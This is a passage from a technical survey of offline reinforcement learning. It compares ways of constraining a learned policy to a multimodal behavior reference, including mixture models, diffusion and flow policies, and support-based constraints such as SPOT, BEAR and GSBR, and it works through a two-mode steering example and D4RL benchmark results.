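The penalty rises quickly as the policy moves away from the modes. If the policy keeps a standard deviation of 0.1 but centers on 0.9 instead of 1, the penalty rises from 0.69 to 1.19. Centering on 0.7 raises it to 5.2. If turning right is worth $\Delta$ more than turning left, always turning right beats an even split once $\Delta$ exceeds $1.39\alpha$. So a modest advantage is enough to make the policy commit to one side, but only a huge error in the value function would move it into the gap. The remaining problem is to find a model that gives these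 penalties when the true distribution is unknown.

### Gaussian mixtures

The most direct candidate is Bishop's mixture density network. With $K$ Gaussian components, training maximizes

$$\log \hat\pi(a|s) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\, \mathcal N\big(a;\, \mu_k(s), \sigma_k^2(s)\big).$$

Training weights each component's gradient by its *responsibility*, the probability that this component produced the recorded action. A left turn therefore mostly updates the component already closer to the left, and the components separate. The mixture is a convenient anchor because its density has a formula, so the learner can sample its own actions and average $\log \pi - \log \hat\pi$ over them.

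The designer must still choose $K$. Suppose a third group of drivers takes an exit at +2, and $K$ is still 2. The best fit keeps a component at −1 and merges the other two groups into one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.51, so the model still averages two distinct behaviors, though over a smaller range. If $K$ is too large, fitting can center a component on a single recorded action and shrink its width toward zero. The likelihood then grows without limit, even though the model describes the drivers no better. This is a real risk with continuous states, since most states occur only once in the data, and the usual fix is to set a minimum width for each component.

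High-dimensional actions make both problems worse. The simulated hand in Dong and colleagues' experiments has 24 action dimensions, so a component with a full covariance matrix needs 325 numbers per state. Responsibilities also become extreme. If one component fits an action better by 0.5 nats in each dimension, its total advantage is 12 nats, or about 160,000 to 1. A component that starts slightly worse then receives almost no gradient and may never recover.

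### Bins with offsets

*Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) uses k-means, rather than the network, to find the modes. It first groups all recorded actions into $k$ clusters and fixes the cluster centers. Each action then becomes a bin (its nearest center) plus an offset from that center. Dividing each dimension separately would produce far more bins, since ten for each of a robot arm's nine joints would give a billion combinations.

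A transformer reads the last few observations and outputs a probability and an offset for each bin. The offset loss is squared error, computed only for the correct bin, so the network can average only actions in the same bin. With two bins in the steering example, the centers would be near −1 and +1, and the network would learn equal probabilities and offsets close to zero.

In one test, a robot arm had to push two blocks into two squares. The 1,000 demonstrations came from a program that chose at random which block to approach first and which square to push it into. The transformer pushed both blocks into place in 71% of runs, and none of the six other methods ever did. In a simulated kitchen with 566 human demonstrations, it completed four tasks in 44% of runs, compared with 24% for the next best method.

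In 2022, a method that could in principle represent several modes did not always produce a usable policy. Many of the other methods kept switching between modes during a run, and the transformer's memory of past observations probably helped it stay with one mode. On a driving task where the demonstrations went around a building in two directions, plain regression reached the goal 98% of the time, the same as the transformer. A latent-variable model never reached it, and a *normalizing flow*, an early relative of today's flow models, reached it 3% of the time.

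The method was designed for imitation, but it could also provide a reference. Treating the squared error as a Gaussian of fixed width gives a mixture whose density is easy to compute. The bin probabilities would need a different loss, however. Shafiullah and colleagues train them with *focal loss*, $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct bin and $\gamma$ is a setting of the loss, unrelated to the discount factor. Focal loss puts extra weight on bins to which the model gives low probability, which helps with rare behavior but distorts the probabilities. With $\gamma = 2$, if 95% of drivers go left and 5% right, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 75% and 25%. The penalty for always going right would then be 1.4 nats instead of 3.0. Ordinary cross-entropy, which is focal loss with $\gamma = 0$, avoids this distortion.

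### Latent variables

A *conditional variational autoencoder* adds a hidden variable $z$ that can record which mode an action belongs to. An encoder network estimates $z$ from a recorded state and action, and a decoder network reconstructs the action from the state and $z$. To generate an action, the model draws $z$ from a fixed prior, usually a standard normal, and decodes it. For example, if the decoder turns negative $z$ into left turns and positive $z$ into right turns, the model has two modes.

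The exact likelihood requires averaging over every possible $z$, so training maximizes a lower bound:

$$\log \hat\pi(a|s) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|s,a)}\left[\log p(a|s,z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder, $p(a|s,z)$ the decoder and $p(z)$ the prior. The KL term charges for the information that $z$ carries about the action, and recording the side costs at least $\ln 2$.

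Encoding the side in $z$ improves the fit only if the decoder's standard deviation is small enough. At 0.1, it improves the reconstruction term by 50 nats, far more than the 0.69 nats it adds to the KL penalty, so the model separates the modes. At 1, the improvement is only 0.5 nats, so the best fit makes almost no use of $z$ and outputs the mean. The reference is then averaged again despite its latent variable.

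Early offline methods relied on variational autoencoders. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ to address extrapolation error. It samples actions from a variational autoencoder and lets the learner adjust them slightly. Kumar and colleagues also used a variational autoencoder to represent the behavior policy. By 2023, Chen and colleagues had listed both Gaussians and variational autoencoders among the conventional models that diffusion outperforms on mixed data.

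### Diffusion and flow models

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. For each recorded action $a$, training draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$, and forms

$$x_t = m_t\, a + \sigma_t\, \epsilon, \qquad m_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1.$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy action, the state and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, s, t) - \epsilon\right\|^2\right].$$

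To produce an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

This is a squared error, the same loss that made the regression policy steer into the obstacle. It works here because the model receives the noisy action as an input. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean action, and the best prediction is still an average, but only over the recorded actions that could have produced $x_t$. In the steering example, under heavy noise ($m_t = 0.1$), $x_t = 0.5$ could have come from either side, and the best prediction is 0.05. Under light noise ($\sigma_t = 0.3$), the same value almost certainly came from a right turn, and the best prediction is 0.96. The early steps average over both modes but move the sample only part of the way, and later steps move it to one side.

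A *flow model* does this without adding fresh noise along the way. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, train theirs on straight lines between a noise sample $z$ and a recorded action. The network $f$ learns a velocity by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|f\big((1-t)z + ta,\, s,\, t\big) - (a - z)\right\|^2\right],$$

with $t$ running from 0 at the noise to 1 at the action. Following this velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$ turns noise into actions with the right distribution. In the steering example, negative noise ends on the left and positive noise on the right, except for a thin band around zero that ends up in the gap because the map is continuous.

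The number of sampling steps matters. At $t = 0$, the noise gives no information about the action, so the best velocity is the mean action minus $z$. A single full-length step from $z$ therefore lands exactly on the mean, and even a perfectly trained flow model sends every car into the obstacle. With two equal steps, 62% of the actions still fall in the gap. That share drops to about 3% with five steps and below 1% with ten. *Compositional Average Velocity Modeling for Efficient Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that one step can be inaccurate even when the multi-step solution is correct, because the learned paths are usually curved.

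These models correct the shape of the reference but make the penalty harder to compute. The penalty uses the reference's density, which for a diffusion model requires adding up all the noise paths that could have led to each action. That takes too much compute to do at every training step. Several methods avoid this calculation.

### Ranking sampled candidates

The simplest method is to draw $N$ actions from the reference and take the one with the highest estimated value. IDQL, which Chen and colleagues use as their closest comparison, does this with a diffusion model. It doesn't need a density or a separate policy, and every action comes from the reference.

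The number of candidates takes the place of $\alpha$. Rank all possible actions by value, and let $u$ be the fraction of the reference's actions that a given action beats. Under the reference $u$ is uniform, and the best of $N$ samples has density $N u^{N-1}$, so its divergence from the reference is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For ten candidates, this is 1.4 nats. Ten are enough when drivers turn left and right equally often, since at least one candidate turns right 99.9% of the time. But if only 5% of drivers turn right, the ten include a right turn 40% of the time.

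Sampling more candidates also makes it more likely that the value function will select an action that comes from a flaw in the reference. If 1% of samples fall in the gap and the value function overrates them, a set of ten candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one such sample, and a set of a hundred has a 63% chance. Gao and colleagues object that ranking limits performance because the actions still come from a model of the old behavior. Their method trains a new policy, although in testing it also samples ten actions and picks the one with the highest value.

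### Using the score as a gradient

Chen and colleagues' method, SRPO, avoids the density by computing only its slope. For a policy that outputs one action, the entropy part of the KL penalty is constant, so what remains is to maximize $Q(s,a) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$. The gradient with respect to the action is

$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) + \alpha\, \nabla_a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s).$$

The last part is called the *score*. A diffusion model already provides it, because the score of the noisy distribution equals the negative of the average noise divided by $\sigma_t$, and the network was trained to predict that average. At low noise, this is close to the score of the reference itself. So SRPO can train a fast, ordinary policy without sampling from the diffusion model.

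For the true mixture in the steering example, the score is $100\left(\tanh(100a) - a\right)$. At $a = 0.5$ it is +50, a strong pull toward the right-hand mode. The averaged reference gives −0.5 at the same point, a weak pull toward the obstacle. At the obstacle, the true score is zero, but it pushes the policy away after the slightest movement to either side.

However, a gradient gives only local information. To get from the left mode to the right one, the policy has to cross the gap, where the pull back toward the left mode reaches about 97. It will cross only if the value function's upward slope there exceeds $97\alpha$. A policy that starts on the left can therefore stay there even when turning right is clearly better. Ranking candidates, by contrast, compares both sides directly.

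In practice, SRPO averages the score over many noise levels, which gives smoother gradients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the objective. The bias matters in the steering example because once $m_t$ falls below about 0.71, the two noisy modes merge into a single peak at zero, and the score pulls a single-action policy toward the obstacle. Chen and colleagues show that the minimum is the same at every noise level if the policy is flexible enough, but a single-action policy is not. They found that performance was sensitive to the weighting of noise levels in maze tasks but not in locomotion tasks.

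SRPO and IDQL use almost identical value functions and diffusion models, so comparing them isolates how each uses the reference. Chen and colleagues tested both on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets on which an expert scores 100. SRPO did better at locomotion, averaging 87.1 to IDQL's 82.1, but worse at AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze (73.6 to 79.1). SRPO also chose actions 25 to 1,000 times faster than the diffusion policies they compared it with.

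Later tests suggest that SRPO doesn't transfer easily. Dong and colleagues ran the official code on kitchen tasks and on a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. SRPO averaged 2.1 on the kitchen tasks and 0.3 on the pen tasks, while plain behavior cloning averaged 29.4 and 33.2. SRPO's settings may not have suited those tasks, but the results show that a learner with a multimodal reference can still do much worse than the demonstrators.

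### Charging for each denoising step

Gao and colleagues use diffusion models for both the reference and the policy. Their method, BDPO, penalizes differences at every denoising step instead of only in the final action. Number the steps so that $a^N$ is pure noise and $a^0$ the finished action. The probability of a whole path is then

$$p_\pi(a^{0:N}|s) = p(a^N) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_\pi(a^{n-1}|a^n, s),$$

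and the same formula with $p_{\text{ref}}$ holds for the reference. Both start from the same Gaussian noise, so $p(a^N)$ cancels in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\pi(a^{0:N})\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(a^{0:N})\big) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\pi(\cdot|a^n,s)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|a^n,s)\big)\right].$$

Each step is a Gaussian with a fixed width $\rho_n$, so each term has a simple formula:

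$$\frac{\left\|\mu_\pi(a^n,s,n) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(a^n,s,n)\right\|^2}{2\rho_n^2},$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the means of the next, less noisy action. At each step, the penalty is just the squared difference between the outputs of two networks. Single Gaussians do no harm here because the mean of each depends on the current noisy action, and a chain of them can end in several modes.

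Penalizing the path might seem stricter than penalizing the action, since two policies could reach the same actions in different ways. But Gao and colleagues prove that the best policy under the pathwise penalty produces the same distribution of actions as the best policy under the ordinary one. The chain rule for KL divergence shows why:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths that end in } a)\right].$$

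The extra term is never negative, so no policy can score higher with the pathwise penalty than with the ordinary one. The term is zero for a policy built by drawing actions from the ordinary optimum, adding noise to them in the same way as for the reference, and reversing the noising process. For any given final action, this policy's paths have the same distribution as the reference's, so it is optimal under both penalties. In the steering example, a policy that always turns right still incurs a total penalty of 0.69 nats, spread over the denoising steps.

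The proof assumes that the reference exactly reverses the noising process and that this process removes all information about the original action. With a learned network and a limited number of steps, these assumptions hold only approximately. But the inequality doesn't depend on them, so the pathwise penalty is never smaller than the policy's divergence from the reference model.

BDPO learns an additional value function for partly denoised actions, which estimates the value of the final action minus the remaining penalties. The policy can then learn from one denoising step at a time, rather than through the whole denoising chain, which would be slow and noisy. On six two-dimensional toy datasets, including one with eight separate clusters, BDPO's samples closely matched the correct tilted distribution.

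The main benchmark used 15 D4RL datasets. Nine are recordings of three simulated robots: a two-legged runner, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each robot has one dataset from a mediocre policy, one from that policy's training history, and one that mixes mediocre and expert data evenly. The other six datasets come from AntMaze and cover three maps. The table gives average scores, and BDPO's are averages over five training runs.

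| Method | How it uses the diffusion model | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDQL | Ranks sampled candidates | 82.1 | 79.1 |
| SRPO | Uses the score as a gradient | 87.1 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion-QL | Keeps fitting the data while raising value | 87.9 | 69.6 |
| DAC | Aligns the denoiser with the value gradient | 92.9 | 76.7 |
| BDPO | Penalizes every denoising step | 94.7 | 83.7 |

BDPO has the highest average in both groups, but the methods also differ in their value functions and tuning, and Gao and colleagues took the competing scores from earlier papers. In locomotion, BDPO's largest lead over DAC is 69.9 to 59.1, on mediocre data for the runner. A single policy collected that data, so it probably contains few separate modes, and modeling them better is unlikely to explain the lead.

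Diffusion-QL trains its policy to minimize the diffusion loss on recorded actions while a second term raises the estimated value, so not every diffusion method uses reverse KL. Like cloning, the diffusion loss penalizes the policy for omitting any recorded mode. The penalty for committing to one side is therefore much larger than the 0.69 nats under reverse KL.

### Passing the value gradient through the reference

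Li and Levine's QAM has the same optimum as BDPO, the reference policy reweighted toward high-value actions, but uses a flow model. The value function scores only finished actions, so training also requires working out how each earlier step of the flow should change. Backpropagating through the whole chain of steps is the obvious way to do this, but it compounds small errors in the network being trained.

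QAM computes the value gradient at the finished action and passes it backward through the reference flow, which isn't the network being optimized. This produces a correction $\tilde g_t$ for every step, and the learned flow $f_\theta$ is fitted by squared error so that, on average,

$$f_\theta = f_{\text{ref}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\, \tilde g_t.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise added at each step during training, and $\tilde g_t$ starts at the finished action, where it equals a constant times the negative value gradient. Each step therefore follows the reference with an added push toward higher value. The noise is large enough that the starting point is independent of the finished action, a condition that BDPO's theorem also requires.

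On 50 simulated tasks in walking, maze navigation and object manipulation, QAM scored 44 in aggregate. Li and Levine also tested a flow policy trained by advantage weighting, which in theory converges to the same optimum but uses only the values of actions, not their gradients. It scored 8. Another version, which had the same objective as QAM but backpropagated through the learned flow, scored 35. So even with a flexible reference and the right target, performance depends heavily on the optimization method. The best Gaussian baseline scored 40, ahead of most of the flow and diffusion methods.

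### What it costs, and attempts to make it cheaper

Fitting the reference takes little compute. Gao and colleagues needed about eight minutes on one graphics card. Most of the compute goes into using the model repeatedly, because each action takes several passes through a network, both in training and in operation. Chen and colleagues put the usual number at 5 to 100 steps per action, often multiplied by dozens of candidates. Dong and colleagues used 6 to 10 steps and found that more steps generally helped, especially on the kitchen and hand tasks.

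Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* that backpropagating through the chain also requires storing its intermediate steps, so memory use grows with their number. They add that QAM's backward pass is more stable than backpropagation but takes as much computation. Their own method has a closed formula for the correction, but it learns by interacting with the environment and has no behavior reference to stay close to.

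Much of the work in 2026 tries to reduce the number of steps. Compressing an existing model into one step can reduce its performance. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports considerable losses for one-step versions of two diffusion methods that normally take 20 and 8 steps. Flow models seem to lose less performance when they use few steps. *Variance-Averse $n$-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) found that a flow policy performed well with very few steps in a maze task with a simulated humanoid.

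A more fundamental fix is to learn the *average* velocity over a long interval instead of the velocity at one moment. In the steering example, the average velocity from a positive noise sample points to the right mode, so one full step lands there instead of on the obstacle. *QAMM* (2026) combines this idea with QAM's corrections, starting from a flow fitted to the demonstrations. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also generates actions in one step, which avoids backpropagating through a chain of steps.

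### Correcting the value function too

A better reference doesn't correct a value function that overrates actions. Dong and colleagues therefore use their diffusion reference a second time. They sample actions from it to estimate $Q^{b}$, the value of continuing to behave like the demonstrators, and add a correction to the usual training target for $Q$:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') + \eta\left(Q^{b}(s,a) - Q(s,a)\right).$$

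The correction lowers $Q$ when it is above $Q^{b}$ and raises it when it is below. Setting $Q$ equal to its target and solving for $Q$ gives a weighted average of the usual target and the demonstrators' value. With the default $\eta = 0.35$, the weights are about 74% and 26%, respectively.

The correction applies only to recorded actions, so it doesn't directly lower the value of steering at the obstacle, but it can stop an overestimate of that value from spreading to earlier states. It also holds back real improvements, because a policy that is better than the demonstrators should have higher values than theirs. In the experiments, the error in $Q$ fell as $\eta$ increased from zero, then rose again when the correction became too strong.

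The published convergence proof requires $\gamma + \eta$ to be below one. At $\eta = 0.35$, the discount factor $\gamma$ must be below 0.65, while 0.99 is typical for these tasks. The weighted average has a unique solution for any discount factor below one, but the proof doesn't show that training reaches it.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with nine others on 20 D4RL datasets, with eight training runs each. Their method had the highest average in all four groups of tasks. It led the next best method by 2.2 points in locomotion, 5.8 in both AntMaze and the kitchen tasks, and 1.6 with the simulated hand. Scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller leads are weak evidence.

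Even with an accurate reference and good value estimates, the penalty depends on how common an action was. Li and Levine report that QAM can struggle when the best actions are extremely rare in the data. They often got better results by letting the learner move a short distance from the actions the tilted reference produces, no matter how improbable the new action was under the reference. Their best version, which scored 46, limits how far each action can move.

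## The case for changing the constraint

A driver approaching the obstacle needs one good way around it and doesn't need to know how often other people go left. Researchers who favor changing the constraint agree that a single Gaussian describes the demonstrators badly, but they conclude that the learner shouldn't have to match any model of the demonstrators' full distribution, as long as its actions stay within that distribution's support. *Learning on One Mode* argues that generative models of the whole distribution overcomplicate learning when only some of the modes matter for acting well.

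In *GSBR*, Xu, Berg and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to improve on demonstrators. *Mode selection* means dropping the worse modes, and *local refinement* means adjusting an action near a good one. A KL penalty applies to both, and the penalty for selection is large if the good mode is rare.

*DexDICE* (2026) compares the two kinds of constraint on problems small enough to solve exactly, using one set of safe demonstrations and one of high-performing ones. When the safe demonstrators performed poorly, a learner that had to match their distribution also performed poorly, while one that only had to stay on their support still got high returns.

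Kumar and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner may choose from. In the long run, the learned values differ from the best possible ones by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,B(\Pi)\right],$$

where $\bar\delta$ reflects the errors that each round of training adds, $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the data, and $B(\Pi)$ is the cost of excluding the best policy. Enlarging $\Pi$ lowers $B$ but raises $C$. Allowing every policy that stays on the support keeps $C$ under control without requiring the learner to copy the demonstrators' habits.

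This argument depends on knowing the support. The proposals below differ mainly in how they estimate it, and several still need a model of the modes.

### Reverse KL without a cloned density

Reverse KL to an averaged Gaussian settles in the gap. Cai and colleagues avoid that problem in their method, TD3+RKL, because they never fit a density for the penalty. They imagine a density that is high at every recorded action and low everywhere else, and treat the policy as a narrow Gaussian of width $\sigma$ around its output $f$. Minimizing reverse KL then amounts to maximizing

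$$\sum_{\text{recorded } a} e^{-(f-a)^2/2\sigma^2} \;-\; \kappa \sum_{\text{all } a} e^{-(f-a)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is a setting. In the steering example with $\sigma = 0.2$, the first sum is about 11,000 times larger on a mode than at the obstacle, while the second is nearly the same everywhere. So far, the penalty does what its name promises.

Cai and colleagues then simplify it. They drop the exponentials, on the grounds that the exponential is an increasing function, and replace "all actions" with the midpoint of two randomly chosen recorded actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The final penalty is

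$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-a)^2 - \kappa\left(f - \tfrac{a_1+a_2}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

Dropping an increasing function doesn't move the peak of a single term, but it can move the peak of a sum. A sum of narrow bumps peaks at the modes, whereas a sum of squared distances is smallest at the mean. With $\kappa = 1$, the value in their experiments, the $f^2$ terms cancel and leave

$$-2f\,(\bar a_s - \bar a_{\mathcal D}) + \text{constant},$$

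where $\bar a_s$ is the mean recorded action in this state and $\bar a_{\mathcal D}$ is the mean of the actions that supply the random pairs. This depends on the data only through two means. In the steering example, if left and right turns also balance among the random pairs, both means are zero and the penalty is flat. It no longer pulls the car toward the obstacle, but it doesn't push it away either.

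So the objection about averaged Gaussians doesn't apply to Cai and colleagues, but their final formula has lost the mode-seeking property that motivated it.

They do fit a Gaussian clone, but only to set the weight of the penalty in each state. The weight falls as the clone's variance rises, on the theory that more varied demonstrations teach the learner about more actions. That makes sense for data from a random policy, but at the obstacle the variance is high because two narrow modes are far apart, and nobody has tried the actions between them. The published settings lower the weight there by less than 1%, so this does little harm.

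TD3+RKL averaged 66.2 on 12 standard D4RL datasets, compared with 62.9 for TD3+BC. The gap was larger on nine datasets that add recordings of a random policy to better data, where TD3+RKL averaged 62.0 and TD3+BC averaged 49.4. Adding random actions produces a distribution with one narrow peak and a low, wide spread of other actions, which is a different problem from two separate modes. The experiments also changed the weight and the penalty's shape together, so the per-state weight alone might explain the gain. Despite the gain, TD3+RKL scored only 20.7 on walking data that mixed random and expert recordings, compared with 106.9 on the expert recordings alone.

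In the same tables, the method of Wu, Tucker and Nachum, using reverse KL to a cloned Gaussian, averaged only 11.4 on the standard datasets. It also scored about zero on walking data from a single expert, where averaging distinct behaviors probably didn't cause the low score. Cai and colleagues blame the entropy part of reverse KL, which rewards a policy for acting more randomly.

### From a kernel distance to a density threshold

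Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, tries to keep the policy on the support using samples alone. It limits the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the policy's actions $x$ and the demonstrators' actions $y$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')].$$

The *kernel* $k$ measures how similar two actions are, for example $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2h^2}$, where $h$ sets how far apart they can be and still count as similar. The table gives the MMD between the drivers and each of three policies, treating each mode as a single point and assuming unlimited samples.

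| Policy | Narrow kernel ($h = 0.5$) | Wide kernel ($h = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Always straight at the obstacle | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Always right | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Left and right equally often | 0 | 0 |

A wide kernel mostly compares means. With $h = 5$, the threshold of 0.05 that Kumar and colleagues used would allow steering at the obstacle and forbid always turning right. Steering at the obstacle scores better than always choosing one mode once $h$ exceeds about 0.9, roughly half the distance between the two modes. A narrow kernel correctly ranks steering at the obstacle last, but it still places a policy that always turns right far from the data. The constraint is therefore on density, because only a policy that uses both modes equally has a distance of zero.

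Kumar and colleagues address this by estimating MMD from a handful of actions. In their simulations, this estimate behaves much as if the data were spread evenly over the support. The effect is modest in the steering example. With $h = 0.5$ and four samples from each policy, always turning right has an average squared MMD 0.37 higher than using both sides equally, compared with 0.50 higher with unlimited samples.

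On mediocre data for two simulated robots, BEAR did better with MMD than with a KL constraint, and slightly better with four samples than with ten. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that performance sometimes declined in long runs, and left open how to match supports in a theoretically sound way. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the case for sampled MMD is largely empirical and reports numerical instability on narrower datasets.

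Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had similar trouble. On mediocre walking data, their BEAR runs averaged −0.2, 19.8 and −0.3 at three different thresholds, while BCQ scored between 69 and 81. Their own method, SPOT, uses the definition of support directly. In every state, the demonstrators' density at the policy's action $f(s)$ must exceed a threshold $\epsilon$:

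$$\max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q(s,f(s))\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_s\, \log \pi_b(f(s)|s) > \log\epsilon.$$

If the density is correct and the threshold is low enough, a density constraint gives the ideal answer in the steering example, allowing both turns without penalty and ruling out the gap between them. A rare turn needs a lower threshold because a mode's density shrinks with its share of the data. If only 5% of drivers go right, the density at the center of that mode is about 0.2.

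But a separate constraint for every state is impractical, so SPOT limits the *average* log density across states and then turns that limit into a penalty. The learner maximizes

$$Q(s,f(s)) + \alpha \log \hat\pi_b(f(s)|s).$$

For a policy that outputs one action, this is again the reverse-KL objective, which SRPO optimizes with a diffusion model. It therefore penalizes a rare turn more than a common one, even though both are in the support. Averaging also lets good behavior in some states make up for bad behavior in others. Suppose a policy sits at the peak of a single mode in 99 states and steers toward the obstacle in the hundredth. With modes of the usual width, its average log density is still 0.88, which satisfies a threshold of $\epsilon = 1$ ($\log\epsilon = 0$).

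SPOT estimates the density with a variational autoencoder, using its training bound on the log-likelihood. Tighter estimates didn't improve performance. SPOT scored a total of 773 on nine locomotion datasets, against 699 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On six AntMaze datasets it scored 360, behind 392 for IQL, a method that avoids estimating the values of actions outside the data.

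Wu and colleagues tested whether the shape of the density matters by replacing the autoencoder with a cloned Gaussian. The locomotion total fell by about 7% and the AntMaze total by about 18%. On data from a mediocre and an expert policy, the hopping robot's score fell from 99.3 to 79.9, although results with the Gaussian varied widely between runs. On data from one policy's training history, which should also contain many different behaviors, the Gaussian was slightly better for two of the three robots. So a more flexible density helps overall, but changing the constraint hasn't removed the need to model the behavior policy well.

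More recent methods build the constraint into the policy itself. They train a flow model on the demonstrations and let the learner choose only the model's input noise. *ReFORM* (2026) keeps that noise within bounds, so every action comes from the flow. *LASER* (2026) takes a similar approach and states its assumption that the model turns all allowed noise into actions on the support. With two separate modes, a continuous map can't satisfy this assumption exactly, because it sends a thin band of noise to actions in the gap between them. A learner with no limit on how often it uses any allowed noise can then choose those actions every time if the value function overrates them.

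### Distance to individual actions

The proposal from Xu and colleagues avoids densities. They draw $N$ actions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ from a model of the demonstrators and penalize an action $a$ by

$$\left[\min_i \|a-b_i\| - r\right]_+^2,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. Anything within $r$ of a sampled action is free, and beyond that the cost grows with distance. The radius $r$ adapts to the spacing of the samples. Unlike SPOT, this penalty doesn't charge for rarity as long as the rare mode appears among the samples.

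In the steering example, three samples all land on the same side a quarter of the time, and eight do so less than 1% of the time. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in one state of a block-stacking task with two modes, where three samples covered only one mode, while eight covered both and the gap between them stayed penalized. A small sample can still easily miss a rare mode, as it can when ranking sampled candidates.

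They used this penalty, GSBR, to improve robot policies through further practice. Across 19 tasks, the average success rate rose from 33% for the starting policy to 95%. TD3+BC, which pulls the policy toward the mean of the same samples, reached 79%. It was within two percentage points of GSBR on two of the four benchmarks, but on the other two it reached 73% and 54%, compared with 99% and 85% for GSBR. GSBR's policy also receives the sampled actions as input, which TD3+BC's doesn't, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. And because these robots keep practicing, they can correct overestimated values for actions outside the support, which an offline learner can't.

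Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, work offline and pull the policy toward a robust center of the recorded actions. Their method, Adaptive Weighted Constraint (AWC), gives each recorded action $a$ a weight that grows as the policy's current output $f$ gets closer to it:

$$w(a) = \frac{1}{\|f-a\|^2 + \epsilon_w},$$

where $\epsilon_w$ is a small constant. After discarding actions with low weights, it finds the *weighted geometric median*, the point $y$ that minimizes $\sum_a w(a)\,\|y-a\|$. A squared penalty then pulls the policy toward $y$.

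The median alone doesn't solve the two-mode problem. If one recorded action is at −1 and another at +1, with equal weights, the summed distance is 2 at every point between them, so the obstacle is as good a median as either turn. Unequal weights break the tie. If the policy's output is 0.1, the right turn gets about 60% of the weight and the median moves to +1, whereas a weighted mean would move only to 0.2. If the output is exactly 0, the tie remains.

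The weights depend on distance, not value, so a policy that starts on the left is pulled toward the left turn even if turning right is much better. The squared penalty also lets the policy drift away from that target. If the weighted value function rises by one unit per unit of steering, a policy with its target at −1 settles at −0.5, in the gap.

A more practical difficulty is that the formulas compare weights only among actions recorded in the same state, and in continuous tasks most states occur once. When a state has only one recorded action, that action gets all the weight, however far it is from the policy. The method then reduces to ordinary regression with absolute instead of squared error, which gives the same error at the obstacle as at the modes. Training on batches may let the method compare similar states, but the formulas don't include such a step.

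AWC had the highest average on five of nine D4RL locomotion datasets. Its average across all nine was 90.3, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC and 90.1 for PRDC, an earlier method based on distance to recorded actions. These results support using nearby actions as the anchor but give little reason to prefer the median.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, keep TD3+BC's squared penalty but turn it off near the data. They train a *Morse network*, which outputs a certainty $M(s,a)$ close to 1 for recorded actions and lower for random ones. The penalty becomes

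$$\left(e^{(1-M(s,f))/\mu} - 1\right)(f-a)^2,$$

where $\mu$ controls its strength. On either mode, $M$ is about 1 and the penalty nearly vanishes, so the learner can stay there without being pulled toward the other mode. Rare and common modes both get a certainty of 1.

In the gap, the result depends on how the gradient is computed. If the gradient includes the change in $M$, moving toward a mode reduces the penalty. If training treats $M$ as a fixed weight, the remaining squared term pulls toward the mean, and so toward the obstacle. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt show that in a toy problem with four modes arranged in a cross, plain cloning ends up at the empty center, while a version weighted by certainty ends up at one of the modes.

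TD3-BST averaged 87.9 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 27.3 for TD3+BC. Replacing IQL's advantage-weighted cloning with the TD3-BST penalty, without retuning anything, raised IQL's average from 62.0 to 71.0. The second result is good evidence that a looser constraint near the data helps, even without a generative policy, but it doesn't show that avoiding the gap between modes caused the improvement.

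### Choosing one mode

*Learning on One Mode* makes the choice explicit. Its method, LOM, first fits a mixture density network with $M$ Gaussian components. It then scores each component $u$ by the average value of its actions,

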